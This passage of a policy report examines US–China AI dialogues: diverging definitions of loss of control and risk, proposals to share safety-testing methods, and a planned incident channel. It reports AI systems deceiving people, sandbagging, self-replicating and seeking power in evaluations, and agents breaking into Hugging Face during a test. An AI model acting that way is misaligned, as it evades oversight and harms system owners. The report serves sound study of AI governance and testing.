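The teams chose a quicker method. At their ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, all about weapons or the people who operate them. Brookings explains that they compared the definitions their governments' agencies had published, rather than looking for a "lowest common denominator". Each team then wrote its own list, borrowing from official documents where it could.

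Brookings (2024) published the American list on 30 August, and the Chinese counterpart is Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). With parallel lists, neither side has to give up a definition to get the other side's agreement. The lists also show how each side thinks, which negotiated wording often hides. But readers have to find the differences themselves.

The first lists of terms were largely military. The teams turned to risk at their 12th round, in Munich on 13–14 February 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams proposed 20 risk terms and each side defined nine. Brookings added its nine on 15 March: catastrophic risk, existential risk, controllability, governability, intentional escalation, unintentional escalation, out-of-control military crises, strategic stability and dual-use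 technology.

The next addition was a single term, "loss of control", on 20 January 2026, and Tsinghua CISS posted its own entry the same day. By then the American list had grown by ten terms in almost 17 months, which is slow compared with the pace of AI development.

### Two definitions of losing control

The American experts define loss of control as a situation in which people are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". They say it could result from misalignment (the system having goals its makers did not intend) or from the system's ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.

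The Chinese entry, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), is by Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute at China University of Political Science and Law. He begins by admitting that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of loss of control. He therefore defines control first and treats its absence as loss of control. By his definition, control is lost if either the system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" or people cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene in it.

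Li's second condition is close to the American definition, but the first is much wider, because an ordinary malfunction can satisfy it. He then lists two kinds of loss of control. One is an AI agent that leaves its planned course and causes unpredictable physical effects. The other is extremists learning from a model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which American specialists call misuse and usually treat as a separate problem. The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, is an everyday word for things getting out of hand, and it can apply to dangerous knowledge as well as to machines.

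A few made-up cases show where the definitions part:

| Case | American definition | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent deletes files its owner wanted, and the owner stops it at once | Probably not | Yes |
| A model copies itself to outside computers and nobody can shut it down | Yes | Yes |
| A trading system does what its owners want, but too fast for anyone to supervise | Probably | Yes |
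| A terrorist uses an obedient chatbot to learn how to make a nerve agent | No | Yes |

If the two governments set up a working group on loss of control, Washington might send people who study deceptive models, while Beijing might send counter-terrorism officials and content regulators. Their countermeasures would differ too. Li takes his from the second version of TC260's safety framework. They include monitoring, emergency response and regular testing by developers, but also filters that block harmful requests and answers. A Chinese official could truthfully report progress on loss of control after improving those filters, even though the filters would do little about a model that hides what it is doing.

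The two sides are closer on the extreme case. Li quotes the framework's warning about systems that copy themselves and seek power. TC260 connects this behavior with AI becoming self-aware, an idea the American experts leave out. An American official who noticed only the mention of self-awareness might dismiss the whole passage as science fiction, although a system could copy itself and seek power without any awareness.

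Li also suggests applying to AI systems two legal tests that international courts have used to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group. A state has *overall control* if it supports the group, for example with money or weapons, and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. It has *effective control* of particular acts only if it directly ordered them.

Under the stricter test, an AI agent that works alone for a day would be out of control almost from the start, because it may take thousands of steps that nobody ordered. Under the looser test, its developer would keep control by setting the task and supplying the tools. A government whose AI agents broke into foreign computers also could not avoid responsibility under the looser test just by showing that nobody had told them to.

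### How bad is a catastrophe?

The American experts define a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a country's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable land unusable. They define an existential risk the same way, but for the whole world. Their source is a book on Pentagon planning in the 1960s, when US officials used similar percentages to decide how much damage American nuclear weapons had to be able to inflict on the Soviet Union.

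These thresholds are very high. Twenty per cent of the population is about 68 million people in the United States and about 280 million in China, so an event that permanently harmed 100 million people would count as a catastrophe in the United States but not in China. California's 2025 law on advanced AI uses the same phrase for the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

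Chinese official language has the opposite weakness of being too broad. In the passages that Li quotes, TC260 wants to prevent risks that could "threaten the survival and development of humanity", but it gives no numbers, and a regulator could stretch "development" to cover almost anything. If the two governments promised to consult each other about catastrophic risks, the Americans could reasonably conclude that no real event had ever qualified, while the Chinese could raise whatever they liked. A useful threshold would need to be far lower than the American one and more exact than the Chinese one.

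### "Controllable", "safe" and "secure"

The two sides seem closer on "controllable", but in China the word also covers keeping content from offending the Party. The American experts define controllability as the ability to understand, regulate and manage an AI system's decision-making and output. TC260 wants AI to develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable manner" and to stay under human control, but it also presents its filters as a way to ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety of generated content".

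A joint promise to keep AI controllable could therefore let Beijing claim American support for censorship. Xi's use of "controllable" is also ambiguous because it could mean free of foreign interference. Drafters could avoid both problems with a more specific phrase. The American list has one under "governability", which it takes from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI: people should be able to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways. Chinese officials worried about loss of control would probably accept that.

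"Safety" and "security" cause more confusion than any other pair of words in these talks, yet the American list defines neither. Zhao Xingyu, of Wuhan University's school of cybersecurity, argued in a May 2026 paper that using the Chinese word *anquan* for both makes it hard to tell protection against accidents from protection against attackers, even for engineers writing only for each other. He wants Chinese researchers to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security, without renaming existing laws and standards. His proposal might help in technical papers, but diplomats would still have to work with official documents that use *anquan* for both.

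Having separate words for "safety" and "security" would not give the two governments the same aims. In Washington, "security" often includes keeping a lead over China. Xiao complains that Washington has moved from governing innovation towards strategic competition, and she wants AI safety kept out of that competition. But Chinese regulators' idea of *anquan* is political too, since they count threats to national ideology among AI's risks.

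Dong Ting, a CISS scholar who joined the dialogue's terminology group in 2023, thinks that governments and companies promote definitions of risk that suit them. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argues that the American emphasis on existential risk from "frontier models" makes Silicon Valley companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe's emphasis on ethics makes use of its experience as a regulator. China calls AI safety a "global public good" that a few countries should not monopolise, which suits a country that American chip controls shut out.

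Her description of the United States fits some American companies and researchers better than it fits the Trump administration, which rarely talks about existential risk. But she makes a useful point about the glossary, that better translation won't persuade anyone to abandon a definition that serves their interests. Dong sees the competition over definitions as a necessary way of learning about an uncertain technology, and does not expect it to end soon.

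### The name "super intelligence"

In September 2026, the two governments disagreed in this way about the name of the technology itself. According to the American account, reported in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But China's statement of 26 September called the new talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term, a polite response that did not commit Beijing to adopting it.

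Xi may have agreed to something in conversation that his officials chose not to write down, or the White House may have mistaken courtesy for agreement. Nobody outside the room can tell. The talks have gone ahead under two names.

The name could still cause practical trouble. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that is far better than people at nearly everything, whereas Trump uses it for AI in general. The new incident channel is for "SI incidents", which the White House did not define. Under Trump's usage, the channel could cover a faulty chatbot, but under the researchers' usage it could exclude everything that has gone wrong so far, including the break-in at Hugging Face, because no system involved was superintelligent.

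The glossaries don't help define superintelligence. The American list has no entry for it or for AGI, and the 2024 Chinese list, by Tsinghua CISS, uses the abbreviation SI for swarm intelligence, the collective behaviour of many simple units.

The teams had discussed the underlying question, though. In the 2025 webinar, Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designs the dialogue's war games, said AGI was a matter of degree. She thought it mattered less whether a system qualified as AGI than when leaders would believe it did and let it make major decisions. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, doubted that current methods would lead to AGI, while Xiao said Chinese experts fiercely disagreed about this. A short glossary entry recording these positions would have helped the officials who had to translate the White House's fact sheet.

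### What else has the dialogue recommended?

As well as giving advice on military AI and shared threats, Brookings' article before the Geneva talks urged the two governments to discuss deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or sound made with AI). It raised the questions of how officials could find out where a fake video of a leader came from and who meant it to spread, and what channel they should use to ask. It called for clear limits on AI-generated media in politics before its use there became normal, because governments had waited too long to set such limits on cyberattacks.

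Two years later, Dong wrote in the June 2026 CISS report that disinformation had "barely entered the conversation" between the two countries, and that when it came up, it was usually as an accusation. She proposes that officials have a few hours to consult each other before they respond politically to a suspicious video. Forging a video takes minutes but checking it properly can take days, so a government that waits for proof looks weak. Her model is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which settled no major dispute but gave leaders time.

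She also expects future propaganda to target AI models as well as people. If low-quality claims about Taiwan fill the internet now, chatbots may repeat them as background in a few years. She proposes that each country publish more of its official records in machine-readable form. This would give models better sources on some subjects, but governments can put propaganda in official records too.

In another essay in the report, Xiao proposes expert talks on the risks of advanced AI, better communication about major incidents, joint discussion of testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cyberspace. Two of these, testing and incidents, were on the agenda that Bessent described five months later. Several American groups had also recommended both, so the overlap doesn't show that the dialogue influenced him.

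Sun Chenghao, another CISS scholar, wants Britain, France and Russia to endorse human control over nuclear weapons too. He also suggests extending the principle to other strategic systems, and says the United States and China could start by discussing in Track II talks which systems it would cover. The terminology group is well suited to this work, since any extension would depend on a definition. Sun also wants the two countries to discuss jobs, climate forecasting and AI for poorer countries, which almost none of the American agendas include.

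The teams have also begun discussing misuse. In Munich in February 2026, they discussed non-state actors, and in March Tsinghua CISS published six essays in Chinese on the subject, including one by Xiao on how the two countries see the risk differently. In their war games, Schneider writes scenarios in which nobody can tell which country had the accident, and Americans and Chinese sometimes play on the same team. The games have also helped participants clarify what they mean by certain terms. This may teach them more than exchanging texts, because players have to act on a definition and see whether it works.

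### Has either government used the glossary?

There is no public evidence that either government has used the glossary in an official text. Brookings does not claim that the definitions are authoritative, and says that official policy will supersede them.

At the webinar, Forrest went further and traced the progress between Biden and Xi, including their statement on nuclear weapons, to the publication of "a common glossary". The dates make this unlikely, because Brookings had already reported the two teams' agreement about nuclear decisions in its article before the Geneva talks, months before either list came out. Kahl was more careful, saying only that the presidents had endorsed a principle on which the dialogue's participants agreed.

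So far the glossary has taken more wording from governments than they have taken from it. The American experts took their definition of an autonomous weapon from a Pentagon directive, and the Chinese experts quoted their government's position at the United Nations, which divides such weapons into "unacceptable" ones to ban and "acceptable" ones to regulate. Comparing the two shows that a Chinese call for a ban may cover far fewer weapons than the American definition does. But some of the borrowed text is outdated. The American definition of transparency comes from an August 2022 draft that the US standards agency had replaced a year and a half before Brookings published the glossary.

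The glossary can help officials most before they sign an agreement, by showing where the two sides might mean different things by terms such as "loss of control" or "controllable AI." It can't make either government keep a promise such as the 2015 pledge on cyber theft. It also doesn't yet cover much of what officials now discuss. The American list has no entry for "evaluation," "AI incident," "red line" or "AI agent."

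Dong sees the benefit in working out why the two sides define terms differently. She said this gave the teams "conceptual meeting points" when other parts of the dialogue had become difficult. Very little of this reasoning is public. Neither side's entry on loss of control mentions the other's, so an American official who reads only the Brookings list won't learn that the Chinese entry includes terrorists using chatbots. The two teams could explain such differences in a paragraph of joint commentary under each term, without agreeing on a single definition.

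## What would sharing AI testing methods and standards involve?

Bessent expects the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, but the American glossary has no entry for "evaluation". His remarks after the Shenzhen summit, as reported by AsiaOne, did not mention testing, and the delegations may still have to decide what they would exchange. A government can share some parts of a test and withhold others.

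### The parts of a test

A hypothetical test might check whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's computers. Testers often use "capture the flag" challenges for this. They set up a practice server with a weakness in it, hide a short piece of text (the flag) there, and see whether the model can get in and find it. The table starts with the part of the test that usually reveals least.

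| Part | In this test | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A criminal with little training attacks a hospital | What the other side worries about |
| Procedure | 40 practice servers, ten attempts at each, fixed tools and time | How to run a good test, and perhaps how to get the best out of a model |
| Pass threshold | The model must capture fewer than eight flags | How much ability the other government will tolerate |
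| Test items | The servers and their weaknesses | Material for training a model to hack |
| Result on a named model | Model X captured 15 flags | How good the other side's AI is |

Two countries could use the same servers and the same threshold and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous, because the result also depends on the testing procedure. A model passes this kind of test if it captures few flags. Suppose there are 40 servers, each with one flag, and a model has a one in ten chance of breaking into any of them on a single attempt. If testers allow one attempt per server, the model will capture about four flags and pass. If they allow ten independent attempts, its chance of getting into each server is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, so it will capture about 26 flags and fail badly.

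The order in the table is approximate. A threshold can reveal more than it seems to, because a government is unlikely to choose one that its own companies' products already fail. If the government has seen unreleased models, its threshold may hint at what they can do. Test results also vary in sensitivity. Anyone can test a released model, but an unreleased model's score may be the most sensitive item in the table.

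### The CNAS proposal

Before the two governments had held any talks on AI, CNAS suggested that they share test standards. Michael Depp proposed this in The Diplomat's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), which CNAS posted on its website on 27 April, less than three weeks before the Geneva meeting.

Depp thought that sharing testing standards and procedures would make AI safer, build trust and be "politically achievable", because military AI systems are rare, so rules on testing, risk and transparency mostly affect civilians. He also expected negotiators to speak more candidly if the talks left out security. His starting point was the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China both signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

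He did not expect the delegations to write new standards. They could try if they included enough technical people, but he thought it would be easier to find ways to share and agree on existing ones. He was more concerned about credibility, because each side would need to report its safety practices and incidents in a way that the other would believe and act on.

The civilian argument works well for tests such as whether a medical chatbot gives reliable answers, but it is much weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a test of hacking skill measures something that criminals and intelligence agencies both want. Washington has since moved further towards treating testing as a security matter. Asia Society notes that the executive order of June 2026 begins to build a classified process for evaluating cyber abilities, and officials can't easily discuss a classified process with Beijing. CNAS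 does not seem to have developed the testing proposal further. Its later work on the two countries covers red lines and the approach of AGI.

Testing open-weight models could partly address Depp's worry about credibility, although he didn't suggest it. If American and Chinese testers ran an agreed procedure on the same downloadable model, each could repeat the other's work and compare the scores. They would find out whether their tests measure the same thing, but would learn nothing about each other's unreleased models.

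### Knight and Singer on how to test

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a 2026 Foreign Affairs article, Christina Knight and Carnegie's Scott Singer recommend that the United States and China discuss how to look for risks "rather than the specifics of what they find".

The two governments would begin with a shared understanding of risk. They will never agree on every danger, but they could agree on a few severe ones that clearly threaten both. Knight and Singer propose building on existing work, such as the International AI Safety Report, in which scientists from many countries assess the evidence on advanced AI. The two governments could then work out best practices for two kinds of test.

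Experts could first discuss red teaming, including how to design the experiments, how to use other language models in place of human testers, and how to look for dangers that appear only when a model is part of a program that writes code or browses the web.

The other kind is the wet-lab proxy study, which tests how much a model helps people do real or simulated laboratory work. Researchers with different levels of skill might try to make a substance in a secure laboratory, some with a model and some with only the published literature, to see whether the model makes them faster or more accurate. The two countries could compare security rules for these laboratories and share harmless experiments that stand in for dangerous ones. In both kinds of test, the experts would not share their methods of drawing out dangerous answers.

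It will sometimes be hard to separate how to test from what the test contains. A program that writes thousands of trick prompts is a testing method, but anyone with a copy could use it to attack the other side's models. A general description of the program is safer to share, although a good engineer might need little more than that to build one.

Knight and Singer compare their proposal to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers while following shared safety standards. But aviation standards depend on regulators who can ground an aircraft and who accept each other's certificates only while they trust the tests behind them. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, China's regulator grounded the model before the US regulator did, and European officials did their own review before letting it fly again. Neither the United States nor China has an AI testing body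 with comparable authority. Knight and Singer also want AI testers to keep screening models after release.

Their other precedent is gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had altered the genes of twin babies before birth, hoping to protect them from HIV. The Chinese government at first praised the work, then punished him, and later outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that people pass on to their children. Knight and Singer say many of China's rules now match those of Europe and North America, "at least on paper". China made this change without a treaty, which is encouraging, but only after an international scandal. Also, no government was counting on gene-edited babies for economic growth, as some are with AI.

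### Which parts each proposal would share

| Proposal | Threat | Procedure | Threshold | Test items | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Probably, within existing standards | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025 | Yes | Yes, so that tests are interoperable | Yes, as red lines | Not discussed | Implied |
| Knight and Singer, 2026 | Yes, for the severest dangers | Yes, without specific tactics | Not discussed | No | No |
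| Sheehan, 2026 | Yes | Yes, or only the broad approach | Each country decides alone | Not discussed | Warnings about new threats |
| Center for American Progress, 2026 | Yes | Yes, in a working group | Yes, by defining a "genuine security threat" | Not discussed | A briefing on the Hugging Face break-in |

All five proposals include sharing test procedures, and none includes sharing the test items. They differ more on thresholds. If the two governments shared procedures but not thresholds, each would know how the other measures a danger but not when it would act. That may be enough for a first exchange, but they would need to share more before either could rely on the other to stop a dangerous release.

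### Who would sit across the table?

The American side would probably rely on CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

Knight and Singer quote research by the US government centre, which found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Standard jailbreaks, which are tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards, drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American systems. These findings are useful, but Chinese officials are unlikely to regard the centre that produced them as a neutral partner.

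The centre is also struggling. In April it hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The head of its parent institute is filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Lee and Hedlin's October commentary for Project Syndicate, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, puts the US centre's funding at $15 million and the British one's at almost $90 million. Both US figures are small for a country whose developers released 59 notable models last year, compared with one from Britain.

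China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its Chinese name means "network", which is a better description because it brings together existing universities, laboratories and government research groups, with Tsinghua University at the centre. In a Carnegie paper, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leaders have credibly claimed official support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

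CnAISDA showed no sign of testing models itself, but several of its members do. Singer and colleagues name three:

- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry;
- Shanghai AI Lab;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

Some of their tests look for statements that Beijing thinks harm the country's image. Others resemble Western tests, such as checking whether a model would give advice on making dangerous chemicals. The Carnegie researchers say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. American engineers who wanted to compare methods would therefore learn more from these laboratories' staff than from the association's representatives, though they might need the association to arrange the meeting.

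### What Shanghai AI Lab found

The best public evidence of Chinese testing ability is *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a July 2025 study in which Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in seven risk areas. Nine of the models were American, eight were Chinese and one was French. The lab could test the American models without permission because their developers sell access to them or let people download them.

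The lab set two thresholds for most areas. The yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The red line marks an intolerable danger, and a developer whose model crosses it should suspend development or release until the risk is under control. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone.

| Risk area | Examples of what the lab tested | Finding |
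|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Capture-the-flag challenges; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge, and whether the model refuses to share it | The lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models in the yellow zone |
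| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on a test, known as sandbagging | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to follow the assigned goal while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Setting up a full working copy of itself on other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
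| Collusion | Several AI agents working together on a fraud | No zone given |

No model crossed a red line, but newer models tended to score lower on safety for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. The lab asked other researchers to pay more attention to this trend.

Knight and Singer overstate the biological result when they write that the lab identified biological and chemical risks in most models. The lab said only that it could not rule out that those models were in the yellow zone, and that it would need a more detailed study of the threats to say more. The cyber result is out of date. The lab stopped adding models on 10 July 2025, and nine months later Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability.

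In this document the lab published the threats, its general procedures, the thresholds and the results on named models. Much of what diplomats might exchange is therefore already public, at least for released models. The lab ran its tests of models acting as agents with Inspect, a free testing tool from Britain's AI safety institute, so foreign engineers would recognise much of the set-up. A meeting would still be useful for asking why the lab set a threshold where it did, or which tests it tried and abandoned.

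### Joint tests so far

National institutes have tested models together, though mostly among allies. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Knight and Singer say joint British and American tests found emerging risks that both countries share and gaps in technical capacity.

Around the same time, a wider network of institutes with ten founding members ran its first joint exercise on an open-weight model from Meta. The testers found that small differences in method could change the results, much as the number of attempts does in the hospital example. An open-weight model would also suit joint testing by the United States and China, because neither would have to give the other special access.

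China took part in the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes, but it was not a founding member of the institutes' network. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that, as of February 2025, China's part in the joint tests was uncertain. Knight and Singer, writing 14 months later, mention no joint test that included China.

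Private researchers have had more contact. A China Focus commentary reports that in March 2026 people from the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how the two countries regulate the most advanced AI. It also notes that the two governments are not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement. Knight and Singer suggest that Britain could help by discussing risk management with each country separately. Britain is a sensible choice because it has a well-funded institute and Chinese testers already use its software.

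### Different aims, private tests and weak mandates

American and Chinese officials often test AI models for different things. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to evaluate their models, but mainly to prevent politically sensitive output, a goal Chinese officials call content security. A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests but explains how to write a computer virus could do well on such a test and fail an American one. If the two governments exchanged best practices without specifying the threat, the Chinese delegation might bring a method for detecting politically sensitive output. American tests can be political too. The American centre's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek also measured how often its models repeated Chinese government narratives.

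The difference is getting smaller, which fits the moderate overlap that the Oxford researchers found on evaluations. Chinese scientists have written SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. China's internet regulator has recently required safety testing and protection against loss of control, according to Lee and Hedlin.

Companies do most of the testing in the United States, and the government can't share methods that belong to them. Lee and Hedlin think the White House accord on superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading technology companies signed in September, leaves most safety tests to the companies. It is unclear whether any agency would check that work or have enough computing power to run its own tests. Companies would also resist any exchange that exposed how they build their models. Knight and Singer would therefore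 exclude methods that need access to a model's inner workings and limit talks on safeguards to external tools, such as content filters.

Asia Society says that in both governments, the people who can test models are separate from the people with authority. It lists nine American agencies and departments that could contribute, including the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the State Department, and concludes that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation. In China, Lee and Hedlin find no specialised central body like CAISI. The internet regulator, the industry ministry, the science ministry and the state planning commission all supervise part of the field.

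The White House may soon narrow this gap on the American side. CNA, citing The Information, reported in October that the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISSI officials, who would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Supporters told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that political staff will alter or play down its findings to please the industry. If that happened, Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt American test results, and it would be harder to meet Depp's condition that each side believe what the other reports.

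## How would the two countries tell each other about AI incidents?

Safety tests sometimes cause accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a similar accident could affect a Chinese company or ministry. The United States would then need a quick way to tell China, and China would need some reason to believe what it was told. The most detailed plan for this is in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a 2026 IAPS proposal by Godek and Elmgren.

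### The proposed dialogue

The dialogue, AIRID for short, would have four functions:

1. The two governments would develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents.
2. They would routinely share information about AI risks, AI incidents and how each country governs AI at home.
3. They would establish procedures for notifying each other of AI incidents.
4. After an incident, they would consult each other and review what happened.

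The governments would set up the dialogue in phases, with a coordinating group to run it and subgroups to help. Each government would appoint a representative to lead, as they did for the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, their annual cabinet-level talks from 2009 to 2016. The subgroups would include technical officials, people from industry and cybersecurity specialists, both military and civilian. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as an autonomous drone that strays too close to the other side's ship.

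Godek and Elmgren want regular meetings because they think earlier US–China mechanisms survived when they met on a timetable. The maritime agreement they use as a model provides for one main meeting a year, which seems too few for AI. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, proposes that senior officials meet quarterly in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, with working groups active between meetings. His *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* covers far more than incidents, including jobs and financial stability. He says he wrote it with an AI model.

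Under AIRID, the governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an earlier IAPS paper by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, offers a working definition of an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse at its job.

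Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set a lower bar than Elmgren and Koh. They count any event that did or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. If an AI agent got into a power company's network and an engineer stopped it before it touched anything, that would be an incident under Wei and Heim's definition, but probably not under Elmgren and Koh's. A low bar makes sense for a regulator who wants to learn from near misses, but two governments that distrust each other would soon stop reading urgent messages if every near miss produced one.

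The two countries would also need to agree on categories of incidents. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. The theft of a model's weights would fall in the first category, and a chatbot helping the thief would fall in the second. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the two governments base a standard notification form on existing work, such as the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents.

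### The maritime model

AIRID's format comes from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), under which American and Chinese officers discuss how their ships and aircraft can avoid accidents. The two countries signed it in January 1998, according to War on the Rocks, and announced a secure phone link between their presidents the same year.

The agreement provides for an annual meeting, working groups of specialists, and special meetings about particular problems. Officers raise encounters they think the other side handled dangerously, and discuss how crews should communicate and keep their distance. They do not try to settle who owns the South China Sea. The people who attend know the work. For example, at one meeting in the Chinese port of Qingdao, the American officers came from the Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet and the Pacific Air Forces, and the Chinese officers came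 from the navy and air force, according to the South China Morning Post.

Godek and Elmgren think such mechanisms last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them. The maritime talks fit this description fairly well. Ships and aircraft keep encountering each other even when relations are bad, so both militaries still have something to discuss.

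The talks have nonetheless broken down at times. Chinese officers failed to attend a scheduled video meeting in December 2020 after a disagreement over the agenda. By August 2021, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), defence officials had not met to discuss crisis management for more than nine months. China suspended the talks, along with other dialogues, in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restart them, and officers met again the following April.

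The agreement's survival is a decent argument for AIRID's regular meetings and post-incident reviews, but a much weaker one for urgent notification, because the maritime talks are not a hotline. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the two militaries did not hold a special meeting under the agreement until September. According to an assessment quoted in The Watch, a US military journal, the maritime talks were among several military contacts that failed to provide a reliable way to communicate in a crisis.

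### Routine exchange, urgent notice and follow-up

Proposals for "incident sharing" can refer to three different activities. Routine information sharing follows a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and might include statistics, descriptions of past cases, or updates on a country's reporting rules. Urgent notification is a message about one event, sent while the other country can still respond. In joint follow-up, experts from both countries review an incident afterwards to find its causes and discuss how to prevent another.

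These activities also need different people. A duty officer can send an urgent notice at any hour, but engineers would probably need several weeks to explain why an agent escaped.

| Proposal | Routine information sharing | Urgent notification | Joint follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godek and Elmgren | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elmgren and Koh | Yes, partly to keep the channel in working order | Yes, the main purpose | Perhaps later |
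| Bishop | Regular meetings and working groups | Yes | Joint research where appropriate |
| Hass and Chan, Brookings | Limited information about attempted misuse | Emergency channels | Not discussed |
| Sheehan, Carnegie | Lessons from regulation; ways to detect threats | Warnings about new threats | Not discussed |
| Depp, CNAS | Reports on safety practices and incidents | Not discussed | Not discussed |
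| Center for American Progress | A working group | An emergency line | A briefing on the Hugging Face break-in |
| Kimmel | Incidents and risks each government has observed | Doubts that China would answer in a crisis | Lessons each government drew |

Chinese experts have asked for some of the same things. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University lists safety-incident reporting as a subject for mutual exchange. A Tsinghua CISS commentary cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for sustained communication. It also criticizes China for not publicly setting out a clear agenda for the talks, which leaves the Americans to shape much of it.

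Some Americans, including MacCarthy and Schonander in their July article for Brookings, thought an emergency mechanism was premature. Two months later, the two governments announced an incident channel, but it did not include the red lines Paul Triolo had wanted in the crisis mechanism he proposed.

### The channel agreed in September 2026

Bessent focused on the channel when he met Chinese officials before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Stan. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. On 25 September the White House announced a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

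Beijing confirmed the idea but not the name. The next day, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance". Exchanging incident notices would hardly do that, but a joint body that judged who was at fault might seem to him closer to global governance.

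Wei and Heim compare incident reporting systems on seven points: the purpose, who sends and receives reports, which incidents qualify, whether harm must already have happened, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens afterwards. The September announcements gave a broad purpose and said that the two governments would communicate with each other, but left almost everything else undecided, including what counts as an SI incident.

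On 10 November, Bessent again described plans for a direct channel for serious incidents but did not say whether it was operational, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen summit, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

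Public sources since Shenzhen still describe the channel as a plan. They give no example of a message sent through it and don't identify an office that would answer one.

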